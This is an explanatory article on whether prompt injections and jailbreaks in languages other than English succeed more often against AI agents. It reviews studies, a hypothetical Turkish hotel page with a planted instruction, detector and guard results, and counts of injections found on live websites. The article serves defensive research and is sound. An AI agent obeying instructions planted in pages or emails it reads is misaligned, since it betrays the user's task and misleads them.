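# Injected instructions in other languages and scripts: are AI agents that read web pages, emails and files easier to hijack?

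## How text that an agent reads can take over its task

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a file system, which it uses to carry out a task for a user. Much of what the agent reads during the task comes from strangers, including web pages, incoming emails and shared documents. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, hoping that the agent will follow them and abandon or change the user's task.

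Much of the research on these attacks and on defences against them uses English. But agents may read text that strangers wrote in any language and in many scripts (writing systems), and planted instructions might work better in a language that an agent's safeguards handle poorly. Whether they do depends partly on which steps in an agent's work the language affects.

An agent works in a loop. Before each call to the model, the software assembles the context, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's task and a record of what has happened so far. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes this loop for agents that write programs, and *Agents' Last Exam*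 (2026) describes the same broad design in the mainstream agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text therefore joins the user's request in the model's input and stays there in every later round unless the software condenses the record.

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers mark off the parts with role tags and train models to give each role a different authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the effect of these tags on models' internal activity. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in every kind of tag, then trained a small classifier to predict the tag from that activity.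 Since the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect.

They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The tags made almost no difference to the results. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when tags marked the whole conversation as the user's words. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, so they can give a sentence on a web page the same authority as the user's instructions if it sounds like a user wrote it.

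If that is right, writing an injection in a less familiar language could make it either less or more effective. A model may be worse at recognising text that sounds like a user's in a language it has seen little of, which would protect it. But Ye and colleagues also argue that much of the resistance in current models comes from memorising familiar attacks, and those may be harder to recognise in such a language.

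Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that when an application fetches outside text, the line between data and instructions blurs, and an attacker can influence other people's models without access to them. Researchers had previously assumed that attackers typed into the model themselves. The team demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the user's open page from a sidebar in the Edge browser. Text on the page affected the assistant even when a human visitor could not see it. They also noted that the risk of manipulation grows when people ask a model for information they would struggle to verify, for instance because it is in another language.

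### One hotel page and four places to stop the attack

Suppose a user who reads no Turkish asks an agent, in English, to summarise a small hotel's web page. The page is in Turkish and covers rooms, prices and breakfast hours. Near the bottom, the owner has added a line asking AI readers to rank the hotel above its neighbours and sign the visitor up for its newsletter. Following these instructions would do little harm, but the user asked for neither. When the agent opens the page, the software adds its text to the model's context, and the model begins the summary. If the summary calls the hotel the best in town, the user cannot easily tell where that opinion came from.

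The line can fail to take effect at four points, and the earliest is text extraction. Some agents read a page's HTML source, some a simplified text version, some the accessibility tree (the outline that browsers produce for screen readers), and some a screenshot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page from one form to another can remove or alter an injection. If the owner hid the line in a part of the HTML that never appears on screen, an agent working from screenshots will not see it. The form matters even when the line survives in all of them, as Chen and colleagues ensured in their collection of 38,675 attacked web pages, each with a clean copy. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of these attacks in its best single text form, and 87.68% when a flag in any of three text forms counted as a catch.

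A detector is a separate model or rule that reads the page and flags suspected injections. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the detector ran before the agent saw anything, and the software replaced a flagged page with a notice that it had been blocked. In the hotel case, this would keep the planted line from the agent, but the user would not get the summary.

If the page gets through to the model, whether the injected line works depends on the model's own judgement. The model may treat the line as one more piece of the page, ignore it, or warn the user about it. Chen and colleagues tested whether models that can detect an injection also resist it, by giving fifteen models the same pages twice, once to classify and once to work from. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. A good detection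 score is therefore weak evidence of resistance, in English or in any other language.

The last place is a check on the agent's actions. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studies what it calls step-level guards, which are models that read the user's request, the history so far and the tool call the agent is about to make, and block the call if it looks unsafe. A request for a summary gives no reason to submit a newsletter form, so a guard should block that call. Fixed permissions can also prevent it without any judgement, since an agent without the right to submit forms cannot submit one. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that choices about tool permissions do much to contain or amplify such weaknesses. A check on actions cannot stop the flattering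 ranking, because the ranking is in the text of the answer and needs no tool call.

Language can affect each of these points differently, and a test of the finished product will not show which one failed. A second brief from the Frontier Model Forum, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), covers people who seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyberattacks in languages other than English. It describes emerging evidence that safety performance can degrade outside English, and says it is unclear whether the models, the classifiers around them, or both are at fault. It recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately. The same advice makes sense for injections, because retraining the model will not fix a detector that cannot process Turkish.

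### Five languages in one task

"The language of the attack" is ambiguous because the hotel case involves five kinds of text, each of which could be in a different language. The user's request is in English, and the surrounding page is in Turkish. The injected instruction might be in Turkish, English or another language. The required answer is in English, and so are the developer's system prompt and tool descriptions. Chen and colleagues recorded the languages of the page and the injection separately because the two shared no language in 24.4% of their pairs, most often with English text planted on a non-English page.

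Studies described as multilingual change different items on this list. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), on attacks that plant false entries in an agent's long-term memory, has a multilingual test that puts the surrounding documents in 20 languages other than English but keeps the attack text in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept all tool calls and tool output byte-for-byte identical. Many of the smaller guards then changed their verdicts. This result concerns the user's request, which is trusted input, and does not show how the same guards would handle an injected instruction in Turkish.

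*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) shows most clearly that the measured effect of language depends on which text is translated. The researchers gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help, and changed the language of one piece of text at a time. Translating the request raised the average rate at which models agreed to fetch the page from 46.9% to 67.4%. Translating only the page produced no consistent rise in harmful answers. Requiring an answer in the language of the page raised the rate of harmful answers from four commercial models from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly because of Chinese and Hindi. Translating the system prompt and the tool descriptions made the same four models more willing to fetch the page, by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points depending on the language.

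*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work. It tested 20 models on short tasks in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the content and the answer. The language of the answer made by far the most difference. Models did about as badly when only the answer's language differed as when all three languages differed, so the number of mismatches is a poor predictor of how badly a model will do.

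Neither Nawal and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues planted any instructions, so their results do not test injections in other languages. They do show that a result about one role does not carry over to another, and that a claim about "non-English attacks" means little unless it specifies which text changed language.

### Injection and jailbreaking

A second confusion in the multilingual evidence is between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people keep using the first term for the second. Willison defines prompt injection as requiring a developer's trusted prompt to be combined with text from someone the developer has no reason to trust. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model. In the indirect attacks discussed here,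 a stranger misleads the agent and the user is innocent, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user asks for something forbidden and no stranger need be involved.

Resisting a jailbreak and resisting an injected instruction take different abilities. To resist a jailbreak in Swahili, a model has to recognise in Swahili that the request is dangerous. The request in the hotel's line is harmless, since it's fine for a model to praise a hotel when its user wants that. The only thing wrong with the request is where it came from. A model could be bad at recognising dangerous topics in a language and still be good at keeping track of which sentences came from a web page, or the other way round.

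Much of the research on safety across languages, including some on agents, concerns jailbreaking, in which the harmful request comes from the user. Nawal and colleagues' study is one example, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) is another. In the latter, users press agents for illicit help over several turns of conversation, and the score measures how far the agent gets with the task. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% in English, 67.1% in French, 73.4% in Hindi and 71.1% in Telugu, while Gemini 3 Flash scored between 46.3% and 48.7% in all four languages. The paper finds no consistent increase outside English, whereas Nawal and colleagues found a jump of 20 points. However, their study measured whether agents agreed to open a page, which is a much smaller step than completing an illicit task. If jailbreak results are inconsistent on the effect of language, they are a weak basis for predicting its effect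 on injection.

### What researchers measure

The usual measure for agents is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the injected instruction asks. The rate depends heavily on what counts as following the instruction. When Chen and colleagues compared detection with behaviour, their judge counted any movement towards the planted instruction, even a partial or failed one. In a later experiment, an attack succeeded only if it met a goal fixed in advance. In the hotel case, an attempt to open the newsletter form would be enough under the looser rule, while the stricter rule would require the sign-up itself. A successful attack need not spoil the user's task either, and the hotel's visitor may well get a decent summary as well as the newsletter. In that later experiment, an agent with a detector also finished the legitimate task in 182 of the 194 successful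 attacks that changed something in its environment.

The number of tries matters even more. Chen and colleagues first replayed injections unchanged against seven agents, and between 0.49% and 4.00% succeeded. They then used what researchers call an adaptive attack, in which an automated attacker revised each injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. Success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. If a fixed text in Turkish had a low success rate and an adaptive attack in English had a high one, we could not conclude anything about the effect of Turkish. Published figures from different companies are hard to compare for related reasons. In 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found several differences that make a quick comparison unreliable.

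Detectors are measured by recall, the share of attacked pages they flag, and by false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages they flag by mistake. One of Chen and colleagues' own detectors blocked 94.53% of pages carrying the original injections and 6.93% of clean ones. If ten in every thousand pages an agent opens carried an injection, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and block about 69 harmless pages, so roughly seven of every eight warnings would be false. Overall recall can also hide poor detection in a particular language. Of the 9,175 attacked pages in the *BrowseSafe++* test set, 8,350 have English in the injection and four have Turkish, so a detector could miss all the Turkish ones with almost no change in its recall.

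A "low-resource language" is generally one with little text available for training models. The usual scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a measure of unlabelled text. The highest class, Class 5, has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers between them. A language can have many speakers and still have little data. The paper compares two official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers, one with two million Wikipedia articles and the other with 5,500.

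Not everyone uses this scale. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers used the number of speakers, the supply of experts or the lack of basic software. Nawal and colleagues grouped their languages by the size of a public collection of web text, and acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of each language went into training the models. Joshi and colleagues put Turkish in class 4, for languages with plenty of plain text but somewhat too little labelled data, so the hotel page is far from the hardest case. Swahili and Amharic are both in class 2. Amharic is also the only language in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's set that doesn't use Latin letters, so its results can't separate the effect of scarce training text on a guard from the effect of unfamiliar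 characters.

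## Three views of how much the language matters

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker gains by writing an injected instruction in a language other than English. Some see language as a weak point, because safety measures cover fewer languages than the models understand. Others expect it to add little. A third group thinks it hardly matters, because a patient attacker can get past any text screening, and real protection comes from limiting what the agent has permission to do. Much of the evidence is about jailbreaking, so it applies only partly to injections.

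### Language as a weak point

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluations makes the most direct case that other languages are a weak point. According to the brief, developers rarely do safety training outside English, and those who do cover only a few languages with plenty of data. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. The brief lists multilingual prompt injection as a separate failure pattern from jailbreaks in low-resource languages, code-switching (mixing languages in one text) and transliteration (writing a language in a script other than its usual one). In this pattern, screening designed around English misses non-English instructions in a document, web page or tool output, and an agent reads and acts on them.

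The argument depends on the model understanding a language better than the detector that screens its input. If the model behind the hotel visitor's agent reads Turkish well but the detector was trained on English attacks, the detector can miss the planted line and the model can still understand it. Better models could widen this gap if they learn new languages faster than developers extend the screening.

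The brief's main evidence is a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested resistance to both jailbreaking and injection. Safeguards against jailbreaking did worst, especially outside English, but the brief gives no figures for injection. In several languages, automated judgments also differed noticeably from those of human experts, which is a reason to be careful with any rate scored by a model.

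The idea goes back to a jailbreaking experiment in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The researchers used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. It complied with 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages (those with little data), compared with 22% in at least one of four languages with a moderate amount of data and 11% in at least one of four with plenty. Yong and colleagues called this "mismatched generalization", meaning that safety training fails to reach an area where the model is capable. They acknowledged that they had shown how the attack worked but not why.

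The 79% figure counts four tries at each request, one per language, and no single language got above 53%. In two of the four languages, about two-thirds of the answers neither complied nor refused, and GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request back into English. *Helpful to a Fault* reports a similar combined figure for agents whose own users want illicit help. One model failed on 59.7% of tasks in English and 68.8% in its worst language, but on 81.8% if a failure in any of seven languages counts. Being free to choose the language clearly helps an attacker, but seven attempts in English would probably also succeed more often than one.

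Translation alone has since become much less effective. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested it on seven commercial models, all since superseded, with 47 requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but only one gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. The effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

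Anyone who still thinks language is a weak point for injections therefore has to explain why injections would differ from jailbreaks. One possible reason is that developers have known about translated jailbreaks since 2023, while research on injection has stayed mostly in English. Another is that filters may lag behind the models they protect. *Language is the weakest link in AI security* (2026), the consultancy ML6's summary of its own tests, reports that filters let more malicious prompts through in Dutch and German than in English, and still more in less common languages. Agents may also be more vulnerable than chatbots to a change of language. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) found that agents became less secure when the user's task was in another language, even with the attack text unchanged.

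Research on models' internal activity suggests a more precise mechanism. Researchers average a model's activity over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference, called the refusal direction, largely controls whether the model refuses. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) calculated this difference in small open models for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it reproduced. At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language would push the model towards refusal as strongly as English ones do. With literal translations, eleven of the twelve model-language pairs scored below 10%, six of them negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues measured only internal activity, so their scores don't show how often the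 models refused.

If language is a weak point of this kind, injections should succeed most often in languages that the model reads well but that safety training barely covers. They should succeed less often in English and in languages the model can hardly read. Researchers could test this by translating the same injections into languages that the model reads well but safety training barely covers, and checking that the model understood them. The view would be wrong if the model obeyed these injections no more often than the English ones and detectors missed no more of them.

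### Does tokenisation explain the gap?

Tokenisation is one proposed reason why safety behaviour might not carry over from English to other languages. A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers derive that vocabulary from text that is mostly in English and other Latin-script languages, so a common English word is often a single token. A word in a poorly covered script breaks into many short pieces, sometimes into single bytes.

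*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. Hindi needs more than four times as many, although it has far more data than many Latin-script languages that need fewer tokens. Script predicts the number of tokens better than the amount of data does. The number also depends on the tokeniser, and the Chinese attacks in *Helpful to a Fault* took slightly fewer tokens than the English ones.

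The proposed link to safety is that training teaches a model to react to dangerous words in their usual form. If such a word is split into unfamiliar fragments, the model may still work out its meaning but fail to react. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, looked for this link in six open models and 38 languages. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the facts, by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to a reply that agreed than to one that disagreed or refused. Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply in 28.0% of cases in high-resource languages and 57.2% in languages almost absent from the usual training data, such as Khmer and Lao. In Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with the number of tokens per word.

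Shah and colleagues describe their evidence as causal, but their tests are correlations and regressions, and a language that takes many tokens per word often has little training data as well. They point to Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, which did well in those languages and badly in others. But Sarvam-M's developers gave it both a better tokeniser and more training data for Indian languages, so either could explain its results. A direct test would change the tokeniser and keep the training data the same.

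Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, report an intervention that supports a causal role for tokenisation, but only for altered spellings in mixed-language text. For text simply translated into another language, tokenisation is a plausible contributor, but none of these studies has isolated its effect. Its effect on injections is even harder to predict, because if breaking words into fragments makes text harder to understand, it should also make an injected instruction harder to follow.

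### Reasons to expect little difference

A model can't follow an instruction that it can't interpret, and most models handle English best. An attacker who switches to a rarer language may get past a weak detector, but the agent's model may then misinterpret the request or treat it as foreign text to translate.

The clearest argument for this position comes from *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026), which studies a jailbreaking technique that worked less well outside English. The paper advises defenders to fix the weakness in English first and not to assume that a multilingual version is more effective. It draws on an earlier distinction between two effects of low-resource languages, which make models refuse less but also make their answers vaguer and less relevant. The technique already got round refusals in English, so translation mostly made the answers worse.

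That explanation applies less well to injections. A jailbreak fails if the answer is too vague to use, but the hotel owner only needs the agent to fill in a newsletter form, and the agent can do that without writing any Turkish.

For injections themselves, the support comes mainly from results. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (2025), hidden instructions substantially changed a model's reviews of papers in English, Japanese and Chinese, but hardly at all in Arabic. A news summary of the study, Rohail T.'s *Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks Alter LLM Reviews of 500 Academic Papers*, reports the researchers' suggestion that training centred on English may make models less likely to follow such instructions in other languages. This might explain the Arabic result, but it doesn't explain why the instructions worked in Japanese and Chinese.

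The other half of the argument is that safety behaviour now carries across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), researchers calculated the refusal direction from English prompts, then removed it while models responded to harmful requests in other languages. Refusals largely disappeared, whereas removing the direction should have changed little if each language had a separate safety mechanism.

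However, Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Ivanova repeated the work on an older open model, Qwen2.5-14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and around 90% in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to just over 40% in the other two. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the 90% may be confused answers. Even so, the results suggest that languages the model knows well share one safety mechanism, which works only partly in the least-resourced languages.

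Recent models differ widely in how consistently they refuse harmful requests across languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each complied with an average of 0.4% of translated requests, about the same as in English. Llama 3.3's compliance fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, while Olmo 3.1's rose from 0% to 13.7%. GPT-OSS-20B also refused 31.8% of harmless requests, so part of its good result comes from refusing too much. These results show that a model can be about as resistant in dozens of languages as in English, but they don't support a general rule that newer models have solved the problem.

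English is the weakest language for some commercial models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared 61 configurations, most of them the same models under different sampling settings. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, including every configuration of Grok and DeepSeek, whereas GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses, which suggests that its lower failure rate in other languages wasn't due to a failure to understand them. That check matters because *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of African languages, found that models with a low rate of harmful answers had often just failed to engage with the request. It also found that newer generations of models failed less.

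One difficulty with this argument is that the same progress that carries safety behaviour into a new language also helps the model understand an attacker's instructions in it. Whether the risk falls depends on which improves faster. A model that refused dangerous requests in every language could also still follow the hotel's harmless instruction.

Some people expect language to add little. If they are right, translated injections should succeed no more often than the English originals, and any exceptions should shrink with each generation of models. They would be wrong if leading models obeyed the translated version more often in tests where researchers had confirmed that the models understood both.

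### Permissions before language

A third view starts from the fact that attacks also succeed in English. Wording affects both whether a detector flags a text and how the model itself judges it. An attacker who can see the outcome can therefore keep changing the wording until something works, and translation is only one of many possible changes. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks worked this way and succeeded far more often than fixed texts.

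When Marx and Dunaiski spread harmful requests over several turns of conversation, the models gave harmful responses in 52.7% to 83.6% of cases in English. The average rate was higher in English than in any of the four machine-translated languages. The comparison favours English, though, because the conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked in English. When native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation themselves, the rate in Afrikaans rose from 69% to 89%, slightly above the 88% that people achieved in English.

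The multilingual test in *Hidden in Memory*, which kept the planted text in English, comes closer to injection. A prompt telling the model how to resist kept the attack's success rate at 0% for five of six models and at 7.5% for the sixth. A stronger version of the attack raised the rate to 55.5% on that sixth model, 17.0% on another and 4% to 5% on two more, but it stayed at zero on the last two. This evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that an attacker can wear down any defence, at least with the effort these attackers made.

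A fixed permission, such as a ban on submitting forms, applies whatever language the hotel's line is in, because ordinary software checks the action without interpreting the text. A developer who sets that limit doesn't need to know which languages the detector handles badly.

There are good objections to treating language as secondary on these grounds. An agent that answers email needs to send messages, so permissions can't rule out every harmful one, and they don't prevent a biased hotel ranking. Revising an injection until it gets past a detector also takes time and feedback. If a translated line works at the first attempt and an English one needs fifty revisions, the language matters a great deal to a website owner who never sees how the agent reacted. Some limits on actions are also enforced by models that read text, so language could affect them too, although translating the user's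 request barely affected the leading guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested.

If this position is right, agents under the same fixed permissions will carry out forbidden actions equally rarely in every language. Given the same number of attempts, a persistent attacker using only English will also do about as well as one who can use any language. A clear and lasting lead for the multilingual attacker would count against this position, as would evidence that most of the damage comes through actions the agent needs for its job and that this damage is greater in some languages than in others.

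### Where the views part

The three positions are partly compatible. A Turkish instruction could get past a detector and the model could try to follow it, only to fail because the agent lacks permission. But the positions differ on several points that researchers can measure, starting with how often attackers plant instructions in other languages. Common, successful attacks would support the view that other languages are a weak point. If such attacks are rare, it might be because they don't work or because English still works well enough.

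The views disagree most directly about how likely a model is to obey injected instructions once it has understood them. A low attack success rate in Amharic could mean that the model resisted the instructions or that it misunderstood them, and only resistance would be likely to last as the model's Amharic improves. Detectors are best compared by their recall in each language at the same false-positive rate, because a detector that flags nearly everything in an unfamiliar script would catch the attacks but make the agent useless for people who read that script.

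When an agent has only the permissions its task requires, the importance of language depends on how much harm the agent can still do. If it can do very little, developers can tolerate a detector that works badly in Turkish. An agent that must read strangers' messages and also send its own gives an attacker much more to gain, and in that case a difference between languages could still decide whether an attack succeeds.

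## What has been found on real websites and in products

Laboratory tests can't show how often attackers plant instructions in other languages, because the researchers choose the languages. The most useful evidence from live websites is *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages. Chen and colleagues built it at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection is one that a deployed browser agent encountered on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 come from BrowseSafe, an earlier collection whose attacks Chen and colleagues don't class as found in the wild.

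### From a million candidates to 32,187 pairs

Chen and colleagues drew on pages that the browser agent read while working for its users. They picked out suspicious pages with a classifier based on a language model and a set of 25 regular expressions (text patterns). They kept every page that the classifier flagged, about 603,000 in all, plus at most 3,000 pages a day that matched a pattern. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages, in which they masked personal information.

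Most of these candidates were harmless. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged every page twice on whether it contained an instruction that tries to draw an agent away from its task. A page needed four of the six votes to pass, so no single model could admit or veto a page. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed.

The team couldn't publish these pages as they were because they might contain private messages or account details. A model rewrote the text around each injection, replacing real people, brands and addresses with invented ones. It kept the page's layout and the facts the user's task required, and the team instructed it to keep each piece of text in its original language and writing system. A second model checked that nothing real remained and that the scenario was still plausible, and human reviewers looked at about a tenth of the pages. The researchers then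 inserted the original injection, word for word, into the rewritten page to make the attacked version. After checking that the injection was still present in every form of the page, they were left with 55% of the pages that had passed the vote.

This procedure preserves what matters for studying language because the injection is the text someone actually wrote and the page around it is still in the original language, although a model wrote the page's prose.

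Chen and colleagues class 37,095 of the injections as explicit and 398 as stealthy, and only 17 pages use encoded text as the main technique. The injections appear most often in body paragraphs, comments and other user contributions, and shared documents, all of which a human visitor can usually read. Attackers who put in this little effort probably don't spend much time choosing a language that a filter handles badly. However, explicit injections are the easiest for a classifier to catch, so the collection may overrepresent them.

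### Mostly English, even on pages in other languages

English appears in 34,457 of the injections, or 89%, and the other 4,218 contain none. Spanish is the next most common language, with 1,475, followed by French, Russian and Portuguese. An injection that contains more than one language is counted once for each. The published counts don't separate live websites from the older collection, but even if all 4,218 injections without English came from live websites, at least 87% of the injections found there would contain English.

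The attacked pages were also counted by language. The last column below divides the number of injections in each language by the number of attacked pages in that language. This ratio is only a rough guide, because an injection in Spanish may be on a page in another language.

| Language | Attacked pages | Injections | Injections per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 | 115 |
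| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 | 63 |
| French | 1,180 | 734 | 62 |
| German | 653 | 350 | 54 |
| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 | 40 |
| Turkish | 116 | 45 | 39 |
| Hebrew | 157 | 58 | 37 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 | 23 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 | 22 |
| Arabic | 430 | 68 | 16 |
| Vietnamese | 286 | 46 | 16 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 | 10 |
| Korean | 768 | 75 | 10 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 | 5 |
| Bengali | 39 | 0 | 0 |

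The Turkish hotel's line is therefore a realistic but unusual example. The injection and the page share no language in 24.4% of pairs, or about 9,400. Of the attacked pages, 8,676 contain no English, but only 4,218 injections contain none, so at least half of those pages carry an injection that is wholly or partly in English.

These attackers wrote in English, the language safety researchers know best, rather than in the language of the page. They may expect models to follow English best, or they may have copied text that was already circulating. Chen and colleagues put 1,071 injections in a category named after InjecAgent, an academic benchmark, which suggests that some of the wording resembles published examples.

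Pages without English can't account for all 9,400 mismatches, so at least 700 pairs must be the opposite case, where the injection has no English and isn't in the page's language either. If attackers are choosing unusual languages to get past filters, their injections should be in this group. But the group would also include a Spanish comment on an English forum, and the totals don't distinguish between the two.

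Chen and colleagues also label 168 pages, less than half a percent, as "multilanguage" attacks. The label is one in a list of techniques for persuading an agent, so it doesn't cover every non-English injection. An ordinary instruction in Spanish that claims false authority, for example, would probably go under a different heading. The 4,218 injections without English are a better measure of how often attackers use other languages, while the 168 may be closer to how often they mix languages to trick the agent.

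The collection has no injections written in most low-resource languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Somali and Kurdish. But it has only three attacked pages in Amharic, five in Somali, one each in Swahili and Kurdish, and none in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, so attacks aimed at readers of any of these languages could exist without appearing in it. The absence of injections in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu is slightly more informative, because the collection has about 100 attacked pages in those languages. If injections in them were as common as Hindi ones are on Hindi pages, we would expect about five.

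The smallest counts are also sensitive to labelling errors, and language models did at least some of the labelling. Two injections are labelled as Zulu although no page is, and four pages are labelled as Latin, possibly because they contain placeholder text. A difference between zero and two in this collection is therefore too small to interpret.

### What the collection may have missed

Chen and colleagues included a page in the live-website collection only if the classifier flagged it or it matched one of the 25 patterns. They did not add a random sample of the pages that neither tool picked out. If the tools miss injections in some languages, those injections are missing from the data, and the later voting could not add them.

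Chen and colleagues' collection may well have missed injections in languages other than English. This is an inference, since they don't discuss it, but a pattern made of English words can't match a Turkish sentence, and the filters in ML6's tests did worse outside English. If the classifier has the same weakness, the collection will be least complete in the languages where attackers have the best chance of getting past filters. A low count in such a language could then mean either that attackers rarely use it or that their injections go undetected.

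This kind of error would also distort the mismatch figure. If one Hindi page contained an injection in English and another contained one in Hindi, a classifier that works best in English would catch the first and might miss the second, so Hindi pages would seem to carry mostly English attacks. The table partly fits this explanation, since the ratios for Japanese, Korean and Hindi are much lower than those for Spanish and French. But unfamiliar scripts can't be the whole reason, because the ratio for Hebrew is close to that for Portuguese, and the ratio for Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, is as low as that for Arabic.

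On live websites, injections with some English outnumber those without by more than six to one, even on the assumption least favourable to English. If the screening caught non-English injections half as often as English ones, their real share would be about 23% at most, compared with 13% in the data. English would be in the minority only if the screening caught English injections at more than six times the rate of the rest. That seems unlikely for all other languages together, since the tools found well over a thousand injections in Spanish, but a gap that large is quite possible for a single low-resource language.

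The later steps may also have removed some languages. Nearly half of the pages that passed the vote dropped out during rewriting, rendering and final checks. If the rewriting model writes worse Bengali than English, Bengali pages would fail review more often. This is also an inference, and the effect is probably smaller than the first.

A collection from one product also reflects who uses that product, because it contains only pages that users asked the agent to read. We don't know how many pages the agent read in each language, so we can't use the counts to work out whether a Korean page is more or less likely than a French one to carry an injection.

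A direct check would be to draw random pages in each language, without using the classifier or the patterns to select them, and have people who read the language look for injections. That would be expensive because injections are rare. A browser company could reduce the cost by focusing on comments and shared documents, where many of the known injections appeared.

The collection records when the agent encountered each injection. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues report language counts only for the whole period. Quarterly counts would help show whether attackers move to other languages as English filters improve, as people who think language is a weak point would expect.

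The evidence so far suggests that attackers do not yet use other languages on a large scale, at least against this agent's users. English may still work well enough that they have no need to switch, but the evidence does little to show whether switching would work.

### Hebrew instructions in OpenAI's Atlas browser

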